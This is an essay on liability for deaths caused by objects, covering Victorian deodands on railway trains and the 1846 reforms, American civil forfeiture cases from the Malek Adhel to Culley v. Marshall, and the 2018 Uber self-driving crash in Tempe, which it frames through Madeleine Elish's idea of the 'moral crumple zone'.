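A bricklayer told the inquest that he had seen two slips in the cutting about two weeks before the crash, according to an encyclopedia article at Knowledge (XXG). Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, defended placing the passenger carriages directly behind the tender. He said passengers were safest there because trains had often run into the back of luggage trains on that railway. His concern was reasonable, since a government report reproduced in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* counted seventeen collisions between trains on the same line in the eight months to April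 1841. But the company could have kept passengers off goods trains altogether.

The coroner was reluctant, but the jury put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, tender and carriages. The coroner refused to reveal the jury's reasons, but they came out anyway. One was that "great blame" attached to the company for placing the passengers so near the engine. Some accounts give a total of £1,100, so a further £100 seems to have followed.

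*The Times* then reported that friends of the nine dead would get £100 each. Mr Palmer, the local lord of the manor, began receiving petitions from them and had to write to the newspaper. He said it was questionable whether the deodand would belong to him, and too early to say who would receive the money.

Nobody received the deodand. An inspector from the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, cleared the company of blame. The Court of Queen's Bench, which could review the verdicts of inquests, then quashed the deodand on technicalities. Sutton found no apparent payment to Palmer in the company's accounts, although the company did pay hospital bills for the injured.

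### Why the court kept quashing them

The Sonning award was one of several large deodands that the Queen's Bench threw out in the early 1840s. Campbell explained the court's usual reasoning in his 1845 speech. A deodand was not legally a punishment for carelessness, so the court would quash a deodand if the jury's written verdict described gross negligence. Such negligence was manslaughter, and the jury should have accused the guilty person instead of setting a value on an object.

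So a jury that wanted to make a railway pay for its carelessness had to avoid mentioning it. This may be why the Sonning coroner would not explain the £1,000, though Campbell was describing the court's general practice rather than the Sonning case.

Drafting a verdict carefully did not help much. In a debate recorded in Hansard, Thomas Wakley, a radical MP and the coroner for Middlesex, told the Commons about a £2,000 deodand on the London and Birmingham Railway. The company had kept a man on after very gross offences, and his carelessness then contributed to a fatal accident. Wakley expected a challenge, so he had the Attorney General revise the verdict. He then took it to one of the best barristers he could find, who kept it for two days and said it "would hold water", but the Queen's Bench treated it as almost worse than waste paper.

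This was probably the case that The Spectator covered in December 1840, in which a jury imposed a deodand of £2,000 on two engines and their tenders. The jury also returned a verdict of wilful murder against Joseph Simpson, who had died in the accident. According to Campbell, a finding of murder ruled out a deodand, so the deodand may have been open to challenge however well the lawyers had worded the verdict.

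### A broken leg was worth more than a death

Juries kept imposing deodands because bereaved families had almost no other way to make a railway pay. Under English law, a claim for negligence ended when the victim died. In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), a man whose wife had died after a stagecoach accident could recover nothing for her death. The judges said this was because life was too valuable to price. Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, pointed out in a debate recorded in Hansard that this made life either infinitely valuable or worthless.

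A crash on the Brighton railway in October 1841 injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the company and won, according to a Sussex Advertiser article reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). His servants' families had no such claim. In February 1842, two months after Sonning, the MP William Ewart asked the government whether it planned to do anything about this. The Attorney General replied that he knew of no such plan, according to Hansard.

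The rule also gave companies a perverse incentive. According to Hansard, Campbell told the Lords that a railway company would be extremely sorry to break the Lord Chancellor's leg, because he could sue, but would "not care one farthing" if it killed him.

Whoever held the right to a deodand sometimes chose to give it to the dead person's family. In London in 1825, the widow of a hairdresser received £50 after a coach and horses ran over him. The widow of a labourer received £10, the value of a cask of ginger that he had been carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1837 Robert Cocking, a stuntman at Vauxhall Gardens in London, died when his parachute failed. The Treasury agreed to give the parachute to a fund for his widow. She never collected it, and somebody eventually sold it at auction. In 1833 a jury apparently used the threat of a deodand to get a shipowner to support a dead man's widow.

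What these families were offered depended on somebody's generosity or on a threat, and no court had recognised a right that the next widow could rely on. Smith, in *From Deodand to Dependency* (1967), saw these cases as signs that the deodand was slowly and haphazardly turning into compensation, but that seems too hopeful. The Carlisle jurors, who took up a collection, better understood how the system normally worked. Still, such offers explain why the Sonning families thought it worth writing to Palmer.

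### Two Acts in eight days

Campbell brought in his bill to abolish deodands in February 1845, alongside a bill by Lord Lyttelton to let families sue. He said he would not abolish deodands unless families could sue, because the fear of deodands might be making railway directors and coach owners more careful. Both bills failed that year. In 1846 Campbell took charge of both and tried again.

He argued that the rules on deodands were ridiculous and that no other country kept them, but his more serious complaint was about juries. Local people who had just viewed a body were angry, he said, and they were judging a company that was not on trial before them. Wakley agreed that the law should change, although he had wanted his £2,000. He also thought deodands fell on the wrong people, since a jury could make a railway pay even if it had checked every wheel before the train left, while a livery-stable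 keeper escaped if he lent an unmanageable horse to a drunken apprentice and it killed somebody.

The main opponent was the MP James Stuart Wortley. According to Hansard, in the debate of 11 August 1846 he granted that the law was absurd but said it gave the poor "cheap and ready" compensation. He worried that under the new bill a family would have to sue the railway's employee, who was usually "a man of straw", and he asked for a committee to study both bills. The Attorney General replied that a deodand depended on the value of the object, not the extent of the injury. He added that if Parliament redirected deodands to families, the lords of manors would want compensation too. Wortley lost by 51 votes to 6.

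The bill that let families sue raised harder questions. Sir James Graham, a former Home Secretary, pointed out that a single mine explosion could kill ninety people, usually through the neglect of an ignorant and badly paid worker, and that the owners might then face eighty or ninety lawsuits. The Attorney General asked the Commons to imagine a railway accident that killed an artisan and a man with £10,000 a year. The company would owe very different sums for the two deaths, though the same act of carelessness had caused both.

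Queen Victoria assented to the abolition of deodands on 18 August 1846. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* followed eight days later and let a victim's close family claim damages for the death if the victim could have sued had they lived.

Butler describes the abolition of deodands as a victory for the railways and calls the whole history "a capitalist's success story". Elisabeth Cawthon, who has studied the inquests of this period, also thinks that lawyers, employers and judges lobbied for abolition behind the scenes. But in the parliamentary record, the railways appear mainly as a threat to the bills. Campbell had heard in April that their influence would strengthen opposition in the Commons, where one company alone could supposedly muster eighty votes. According to R. W. Kostal's *Law and English Railway Capitalism* (1994), the offer to abolish deodands reduced the companies' hostility to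 the compensation bill.

Kostal's version accounts for more of the evidence. The railways had good reason to want deodands abolished but none to want lawsuits from widows, so pairing the bills gave them something in return for the new liability. Abolition was a small concession, though, because the courts were already quashing the large awards. The senior judges also supported abolition, as did Wakley, who had spent weeks trying to make a railway pay.

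### Who would have got the money

The table uses the figures from Sonning to show how much the change mattered. It assumes that each of the nine dead left a family that lost £300 in future support, just under six years of income at £1 a week. The £300 is invented, but the £1,000 and the £100 are the actual sums from 1841 and 1842. The table leaves out legal costs.

| What happens | Crown or lord of the manor | The nine families | The company |
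|---|---|---|---|
| The deodand stands and its holder keeps it | Gains £1,000 | Nothing | Loses £1,000 |
| The deodand stands and its holder gives each family £100 | Gains £100 | Gain £900 | Loses £1,000 |
| The court quashes the deodand, as it did | Nothing | Nothing | Pays only some hospital bills |
| The 1846 Act applies and the families prove negligence | Nothing | Gain £2,700 | Loses £2,700 |
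| The 1846 Act applies and they fail to prove it | Nothing | Nothing | Loses nothing |

The families do best under the 1846 Act, but only if they can prove negligence. That might have been difficult at Sonning, because the inspector had cleared the company. The families could have used the bricklayer's evidence of earlier slips, but they would also have had to answer Brunel's argument about the carriages.

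The Crown gave up little. One MP believed that deodands brought the monarch £700 or £800 a year. The government called the right trifling, because the Queen's Bench quashed deodands in almost every case. Both statements can be roughly true if owners kept paying small deodands and challenged only large ones. The corporation of Liverpool had more to lose, and Hansard records that it petitioned against the bill.

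The Act removed a limit on what owners could owe for a death. Before 1846, a carrier whose £2 cart killed a father of ten owed at most £2 as a deodand, much as noxal surrender had limited a Roman owner's loss. Afterwards he could owe the family hundreds of pounds, although a man who lived by a £2 cart probably couldn't pay that much. A railway company could, and by 1852 there was a complaint that a company would have to pay £20,000 for killing a Lord Chancellor who had paid the same fare as any other passenger, about twopence halfpenny a mile (Dickens Journals Online).

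That complaint was self-serving, but it described a real feature of the new law. Unlike deodands, damages depended on the victim's income, so a company had more reason to protect a rich passenger than a stonemason in third class.

Wortley's fear that the poor would lose out was largely right, because many families could not use the Act. A niece who had depended entirely on her uncle had no claim, as the magazine *All the Year Round* pointed out in an article at Dickens Journals Online. Someone also had to administer the dead person's estate before suing, which the poor could seldom afford. Workers' families did worst, because judges held that an employee had accepted the dangers of a job by taking it. On the railways, these families were a large group. According to the government's figures for 1841, 28 company servants died in railway accidents that did not endanger the public, while 24 people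 died in accidents beyond the passengers' control, and the figures for servants were incomplete.

### Blaming the train or fining the company

Some Victorians thought that deodands had begun as a belief in cursed objects, and Campbell joked that church bells escaped forfeiture because they were blessed. Oliver Wendell Holmes traced the deodand to vengeance on the thing itself. The inquests offer little evidence that jurors thought in either way. An object was never the defendant, as Kirton-Darling stresses, and a jury could explain a death without naming any object. The jurors at Boston blamed rocks worth fourpence so that a shipowner could keep his ship, and it is hard to believe that they were angry with the rocks.

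By the 1840s the deodand was in practice little different from a fine on the owner. Smith attributed the large awards to the old rule about moving things, which obliged juries to name the whole train, and they could not plausibly give a train a low value. Kirton-Darling replies that juries had been undervaluing things for centuries. The evidence favours Kirton-Darling. The jury in the Jane Hazell case named only one wagon out of three, and it chose £10 to express a view of steam carriages rather than to estimate what one was worth. The railway awards were also round numbers, which suggests that they were not valuations. In a March 1845 debate recorded in Hansard, Campbell himself conceded that a deodand might be a money penalty without any forfeiture of the thing.

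So naming the train did not shield the Great Western. The jury named it to penalise the company, because the law gave jurors no direct way to fine a railway for carelessness. The company escaped because the verdict's form differed from its purpose, which let the court hold the jury to a rule about objects and ignore what everybody in the room knew about the carriages.

Deodands probably did not make railways much safer. Accidents of a public nature killed 22 people in the last five months of 1840 and only 24 in the whole of 1841, so the death rate fell while juries were making their largest awards. But the officials who compiled these figures credited better signals, better timetables and the prosecution of engine drivers. They had an interest in saying so because their own department had recommended some of the changes, but deodands are not a more likely cause, since the courts usually cancelled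 the fines.

A coroner's jury met within days, near the place of death, and cost the family nothing. When deodands were abolished in 1846, it lost the power to attach a sum of money to its opinion of a company, though such sums had rarely survived a challenge. In 1852 a boiler exploded at a sawmill in Wapping and killed Charles Varrall, a bricklayer working on a nearby roof. The jury returned a verdict of accidental death and added that the owner, Mark Tomkins, was guilty of great neglect. Tomkins owed nothing as a result of that verdict, and any relatives of Varrall who wanted money from him would have had to sue.

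## Ships and seized property as defendants in American law

In the 1840s, while English juries were setting deodands on railway engines, American courts were hearing lawsuits against ships. These were in rem actions, in which the plaintiff sues a thing instead of its owner. Some in rem cases are therefore named after the property, as in *United States v. $8,850*. The owner may come to court to defend the thing, but the case can go ahead without the owner.

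### How to sue a ship

Suppose a Portuguese ship worth $50,000 runs into a fishing boat off Boston and does $20,000 of damage. The ship's owner lives in Lisbon, where the fisherman can't easily sue. But the ship is in Boston harbour and may leave tomorrow, so the fisherman asks a federal court to arrest it. A court officer goes aboard and takes custody.

The court then gives notice of the case, so that the owner, a lender, an unpaid sailor or anyone else with an interest in the ship can come forward. An owner who wants to keep trading can post a bond, a guarantee to pay, and take the ship back. In *The Palmyra* (1827), the U.S. Supreme Court called such a guarantee "a mere substitute for the thing itself". If the fisherman wins and there is no bond, the court sells the ship. He gets his $20,000 out of the sale price, and the owner gets whatever remains after costs and other claims. If the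 damage had been $80,000, the ship could have yielded only $50,000, and the fisherman would have had to pursue the owner for the rest.

A government can use the same procedure to punish. In a forfeiture, it sues the ship and keeps the full sale price, however small the damage was.

### The brig Malek Adhel

The *Malek Adhel* left New York on 30 June 1840 for Guaymas, on Mexico's Pacific coast. Its captain, Joseph Nunez, forgot to wind the chronometer, the clock sailors used to work out their position, and it stopped within a week. The first mate described what Nunez did next in testimony printed in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Brig Malek Adhel* (1844), also known as *Harmony v. United States*.

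On 6 July he fired a blank from the brig's cannon to stop a British ship and borrow its chronometer. A few days later he stopped an American brig, the *Sullivan*, with a live shot. He swapped his American flag for a foreign one, told his crew not to speak English, and asked for lamp oil, although he had a year's supply. When the *Sullivan* sailed on without giving him any, he had his gunner fire at it.

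One night in August Nunez fired at a Portuguese ship whose captain would not come aboard, and sent a party with pistols to fetch him. He charged the captain $20 for the shot and $10 for a keg of oil that the cannon's recoil had knocked over. Nunez's men came back with $20, a jar of sweetmeats and a dog. Their leader said he had been ashamed to ask for the other $10. Then a British brig, the *Albert*, collided with the *Malek Adhel*. Nunez had five shots fired and offered his crew $500 to bring him the *Albert*'s captain for a flogging.

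At Bahia, in Brazil, the crew refused to work until they had seen the American consul. A United States warship seized the brig, and a navy crew eventually sailed it to Baltimore, where the government sued both the ship and its cargo, mainly under an 1819 Act against piracy. Nunez spent some time in jail in Rio de Janeiro. The mate later met him there, out of jail, and Nunez said he was going to take command of the brig again.

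The owners, Peter Harmony and his partners in New York, claimed their property in court. The government's lawyers admitted that the owners had never planned or authorised the attacks, and that the brig had carried only the usual equipment for its voyage. The owners' lawyer argued that a shipowner is liable for a captain's carelessness but not for deliberate wrongs that go beyond his job. He asked why the vessel should be liable if its owners were not.

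Justice Joseph Story, writing for a unanimous court, condemned the brig anyway. Congress had made no exception for innocent owners, and he saw nothing new in treating a vessel as the offender. Maritime courts did so "from the necessity of the case", because they often had no other adequate way to stop the offence or to secure payment for the victim. He quoted Chief Justice John Marshall, who had conceded in an earlier case that inanimate matter can commit no offence but reasoned that a ship acts through its crew and master. Story added that an owner who entrusts a ship to a captain implicitly accepts the risk of losing it through the captain's wrongs.

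The cargo went back to the owners because Congress had not mentioned cargo in the Act, and Story would not read a harsher penalty into a penal law than its words contained. Under the law of nations, courts generally confiscated cargo only if its owner had joined in the offence or authorised it. The government's lawyer had asked why the ship and the cargo should be treated differently when the same people owned both. It's a fair question, since the partners were equally innocent in either case. The reason must be that only the brig was used to carry out the attacks.

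Necessity is only a partly convincing reason for taking this brig. Nunez was out of reach, but the owners lived in New York and had come to court. The forfeiture also did not compensate anyone, because the Act split the proceeds between the United States and the captors and gave the Portuguese captain no share. Prevention is the better justification, and the government's lawyer relied on it when he said that Congress wanted to break up the means of committing the crime.

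If the owners' lawyer was right about the ordinary law, a lawsuit against Harmony and his partners would have failed, and they lost the brig only because the court treated it as the offender. That treatment also limited their loss to the ship, much as noxal surrender would have done.

### No conviction needed

Story had already decided in *The Palmyra* that a court could condemn a ship without first convicting a person. The *Palmyra* was a privateer, a private warship with a royal licence to attack enemy vessels. An American naval ship captured it in 1822 after a short fight. Its Spanish licence was for a 93-ton schooner under a Captain Llanger, but the *Palmyra* was a 160-ton brig under a Captain Escura.

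The ship's defenders argued that the government had to convict somebody of the piracy before it could take the ship, because at common law a felon's goods went to the Crown only after a conviction. Story replied for the U.S. Supreme Court that this rule had never applied when a statute made the thing itself forfeit, because the offence then attached "primarily to the thing". He added that Congress had provided no personal punishment for "piratical aggression" short of piracy proper, so if forfeiture depended on a conviction, no court could have ordered it in such cases.

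The justices split on whether the facts justified forfeiting the *Palmyra*, which left the lower court's acquittal of the ship in place. They did agree to cancel the $10,288.58 in damages that the lower court had awarded for the capture, because the crew had acted so suspiciously.

### The leased yacht

In civil forfeiture, the government sues property that it connects to a crime, whether or not it prosecutes anybody. Congress has used forfeiture against smuggled goods and the ships that carried them since 1789, and lawmakers gradually extended it to property on land. In 1878 a landlord lost a distillery because the tenant had cheated on the liquor tax. In 1921 a seller who had supplied a taxi on credit lost his interest in the car after someone used it to hide untaxed spirits.

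Puerto Rico applied this rule to Pearson Yacht Leasing. In 1971 the company leased a yacht to two residents under a contract that forbade unlawful use. The authorities found marijuana aboard in May 1972 and seized the yacht in July. Puerto Rican law required them to notify anyone with a known interest in the yacht within ten days, and gave those notified fifteen days to object. The police notified the lessees, in whose names alone the yacht was registered, and the lessees did nothing. Pearson found out only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. By then the government had taken it for official use, at an appraised value of $19,800.

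In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both the seizure of a yacht without warning and its forfeiture. Justice William Brennan wrote that an owner who knew the police were coming could sail the yacht away. Justice William O. Douglas replied that the police had waited two months, so the seizure could not have been very urgent.

Brennan's opinion also gave a short history of the deodand. It had never become part of American common law, he wrote, but it had probably helped shape the English customs forfeitures that American colonies copied. He then offered modern reasons for forfeiture. It stops further illegal use of the property and makes crime less profitable. It may also make companies that lease or lend property more careful about whom they trust.

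The argument about care works reasonably well for a leasing company. Suppose a firm has a hundred yachts worth $19,800 each, and the police seize two a year. If checking its customers would cut that to one, the firm would save $19,800 a year, so it should be willing to spend up to $198 a yacht each year on checks. It has this incentive even though it will still sometimes lose a yacht through no fault of its own.

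Brennan left room for exceptions. He thought it would be hard to justify taking property stolen from its owner, or property whose owner had done everything reasonable to prevent the crime. Pearson had not tried to prove that it had taken such precautions. Douglas thought the company wholly innocent and said that, as far as anyone knew, the police had found only one marijuana cigarette. He urged his colleagues to be as moderate as the juries that had set low deodands, but those juries could choose the amount, while under the Puerto Rican law the government took the whole yacht.

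### The wife's half of a Pontiac

Tina Bennis's case tested the possible exception that Brennan had left open for innocent owners. She and her husband John owned an eleven-year-old Pontiac, bought for $600. Detroit police caught John in it with a prostitute, a court convicted him of gross indecency, and the state sued to take the car as a public nuisance. Tina had paid for her share with her own earnings, and on the night of his arrest she had called Missing Persons because he had not come home from work. The trial judge could have given her half the proceeds but declined because the couple had another car and there would be "practically nothing left" after costs.

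Tina Bennis lost by five votes to four in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996). Chief Justice William Rehnquist relied on what he called a long and unbroken line of cases, including *The Palmyra* and the *Malek Adhel*, in which an owner's ignorance was no defence. He also pointed out that Michigan already made car owners pay for the negligence of anyone they allowed to drive. Justice John Paul Stevens replied in dissent that such payments compensate a victim, whereas forfeiture punishes. Stevens seems right on this point, since nobody in the case was seeking compensation.

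Stevens also doubted that taking the car could make anyone more careful. Pearson could have investigated its customers, but Tina Bennis had lent a car to her husband of nine years to drive to work at a steel mill. Stevens didn't suggest any precaution she had missed, and it is hard to think of a reasonable one.

The majority also took an argument from a 1926 case about a car that had carried illegal liquor. If innocence is a defence, wrongdoers can put their property in a relative's name, and the relative can claim to have known nothing. Under strict forfeiture, the state does not have to disprove that claim. Such collusion is a real problem in general, but the law could require owners to prove their innocence, and nobody seriously doubted that Tina Bennis was innocent.

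Some of the justices who voted against her were uneasy. Justice Clarence Thomas called the case a reminder that the Constitution "does not prohibit everything that is intensely undesirable". He warned that forfeiture could become a roulette wheel for raising money from unlucky owners, but thought legislators were mainly responsible for preventing this. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg trusted Michigan's courts to stop exorbitant uses of the law.

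### Twenty months without a car

Some legislatures protect innocent owners. In Alabama, an owner could get her car back by proving that she had not known about the drug crime. In February 2019, police there stopped Halima Culley's son in a car she had bought for him to use at university, found marijuana and a loaded handgun, and took the car. The same week, police elsewhere in the state arrested a friend of Lena Sutton's for trafficking methamphetamine and took the car she had lent him. Both women won their cases as innocent owners, Sutton after fifteen months and Culley after twenty.

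They also sued over the wait, seeking an early hearing at which a judge would decide whether the police could keep a car until the forfeiture case was over. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a timely forfeiture hearing but not a separate hearing before it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that Congress had not provided early hearings in the customs law of 1789, and that nobody had found an American forfeiture statute from before the late twentieth century that required one.

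He also blamed the women for much of the delay. Alabama had filed its case against Culley's car within ten days, but she took six months to answer and another year to argue that she was an innocent owner. She got the car back less than six weeks after that. Alabama law had also let owners recover a car sooner by posting a bond for double its value. A shipping company with a bank's backing might manage that, but the owner of a $10,000 car would have needed security for $20,000. Since 2022, Alabama law has let innocent owners ask for a faster hearing.

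Dan Alban, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice (2024), which campaigns against forfeiture, called the ruling "deeply disappointing" because owners can wait years for any hearing.

### What the owner loses by not being the defendant

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority in *Culley*, but in a separate opinion that Thomas joined he questioned whether history supports modern forfeiture. The early cases mostly concerned piracy, customs and taxes. A ship could leave port, and American courts then often had no power over the ship, its crew or its owners. Gorsuch asked how that could justify taking property today, when the government can bring the wrongdoer to court. He also noted that Story had refused to extend forfeiture from the *Malek Adhel* to its cargo, while many modern laws cover anything that made a crime easier, including a car in which somebody once bought drugs.

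His objection seems strong for cars like Culley's. The police had arrested her son, they knew where to find her, and she could have answered a lawsuit in her own name. Securing payment is still a good reason to arrest a foreign ship after a collision, since otherwise the fisherman in Boston might get nothing.

An owner in a forfeiture case also has fewer protections than a criminal defendant. Alabama would have had to prove Culley's guilt beyond reasonable doubt to fine her for a crime, but it needed only enough evidence to link her car to a drug crime in order to take it. It was then up to her to prove that she had known nothing about the crime. Gorsuch cited an estimate, from a group that opposed Alabama in the case, that up to 80 per cent of civil forfeitures come without a criminal conviction. No court had to decide whether those owners were guilty of a crime, though the figure doesn't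 show how many were innocent, because some people never contest a seizure and prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

The police may also profit from forfeiture. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented with two colleagues, wrote that in 32 states and the federal system the proceeds go to law enforcement agencies' own budgets. Federal forfeitures alone brought in $2.5 billion in 2018. According to Gorsuch, some agencies reportedly concentrate on small sums of cash and cheap items, because owners would spend more on a lawyer than the property is worth. Innocent owners who need their cars for work may well pay to get them back. In Detroit, car owners alleged that the county charged $900 after a first seizure and $2,700 after a third.

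Gorsuch wondered whether all this had revived the deodand. He had in mind the lords who bought the right to deodands from the Crown and then had an interest in continuing the practice. The comparison is apt, although many police departments keep what they seize, while the juries that set deodands had no share in the money.

*Culley* left most of these questions open. Gorsuch and Thomas want the Court to examine them in a later case. The three dissenters described many of the same abuses, so five of the nine justices have criticized how forfeiture is used. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Issues Flawed Ruling in Asset Forfeiture Case* describes Gorsuch's opinion as a sign that the Court may still curb forfeiture.

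## The Uber test car in Tempe: blame falls on the safety driver

Alabama police took Halima Culley's car because of what her son had done in it. When a self-driving Volvo killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the police kept the car only as evidence, and prosecutors charged the safety driver.

The pedestrian, 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg, died on the night of 18 March 2018. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Uber had built the driving system and was testing it on public roads, so it was both developer and deployer. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, to watch the road and take over if the system failed.

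### The last six seconds

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 44 mph. The system detected her from about 350 feet away.

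| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer round it |
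| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, and too late to steer round; the system holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. That was a strange omission, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

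Uber deliberately designed the car not to brake hard right away. It worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so when avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the system waited one second to check the hazard and give the safety driver time to take over. But it did not alert the driver when that second began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though hard braking would have softened the impact.

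The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with twenty variations in how Herzberg crossed the road. With no reaction from the driver, its standard system avoided her in seventeen and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham, a British research centre, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

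### Vasquez's phone and Uber's cameras

A camera inside the car filmed Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and up one second before it. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed.

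Vasquez told investigators she had been using the tablet on the dashboard, but its data show she had not touched it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work phone on her knee, which was running Uber's messaging program, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, Uber's messages helped to distract her. The NTSB didn't reach that conclusion, and the camera had filmed her putting a phone in the console before she set off.

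Uber banned operators from using phones but did little to enforce the ban. Supervisors rarely checked the camera footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed the safety driver's. Even so, Uber had caught eighteen operators using phones in the eleven months to February 2018, of whom it fired nine and retrained the rest. The testing division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

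Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record what the system did. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two operators per car. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes pressure from Uber's leaders to "crush miles", although the company says that cost played no part in the change. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He urged them to put a second person back in each car and said that a much smaller fleet would make an accident less likely.

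The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Crossing there was illegal, but a brick pattern on the median looked like a path. The city replaced it with rocks after her death.

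### One defendant

The law firm Jones Day (2019) reports that Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign. The county's prosecutors sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County for a decision about Vasquez, since the conflict concerned only Uber. Polk wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety practices.

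*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, says that Vasquez was facing a charge of negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. Street safety advocates objected that prosecutors had left out her employer, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020).

Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was a matter of "when" once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

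Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash for an undisclosed sum. Vasquez was punished and Uber paid the compensation, which is the usual result when an employee harms somebody at work. This helps the victim's family, because Uber's operators earned only about $20 to $24 an hour and could probably have paid little themselves. Uber also had to stop testing in Arizona.

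### Elish's moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can play a similar part when the system fails. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it, even if nobody planned it. Elish posted the first version of the paper in 2016, two years before Herzberg died.

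The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a 2015 study by Elish and Tim Hwang of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. Federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this. Meanwhile, autopilots took over more of the flying. Elish concludes that pilots remained responsible even as they came to share control with the autopilot.

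One of her two main examples is the partial meltdown in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes were useless because somebody had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from another tank. They thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

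Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage played down the control room's design and the decisions of the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. At the steepest angles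 the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the correct response.

French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's reactions. A CNN report, typical of American coverage, concentrated on the pilots. It mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

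Elish retells accidents from official reports and journalism, then compares their causes with the press coverage. This method works well for showing how a crumple zone can form, but it can't show how often one does, because she chose famous accidents that fit the idea and quotes a handful of headlines without counting the rest. She limits her claims to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. Later experiments have tested more directly how people assign blame after a machine hands control to a human.

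Elish includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the New York Times blamed the computer. She explains that the facts emerged slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned. She therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. This is plausible, but it rests on one case that she explained afterwards.

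### How much of the blame was Vasquez's?

The crash in Tempe was sudden and highly publicised, and much of what followed fits Elish's theory. The first headlines said that a self-driving Uber had killed a pedestrian. Coverage turned to Vasquez after footage came out showing her looking down. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault but that charges against the driver were possible. Vasquez was the only person convicted of a crime over the crash.

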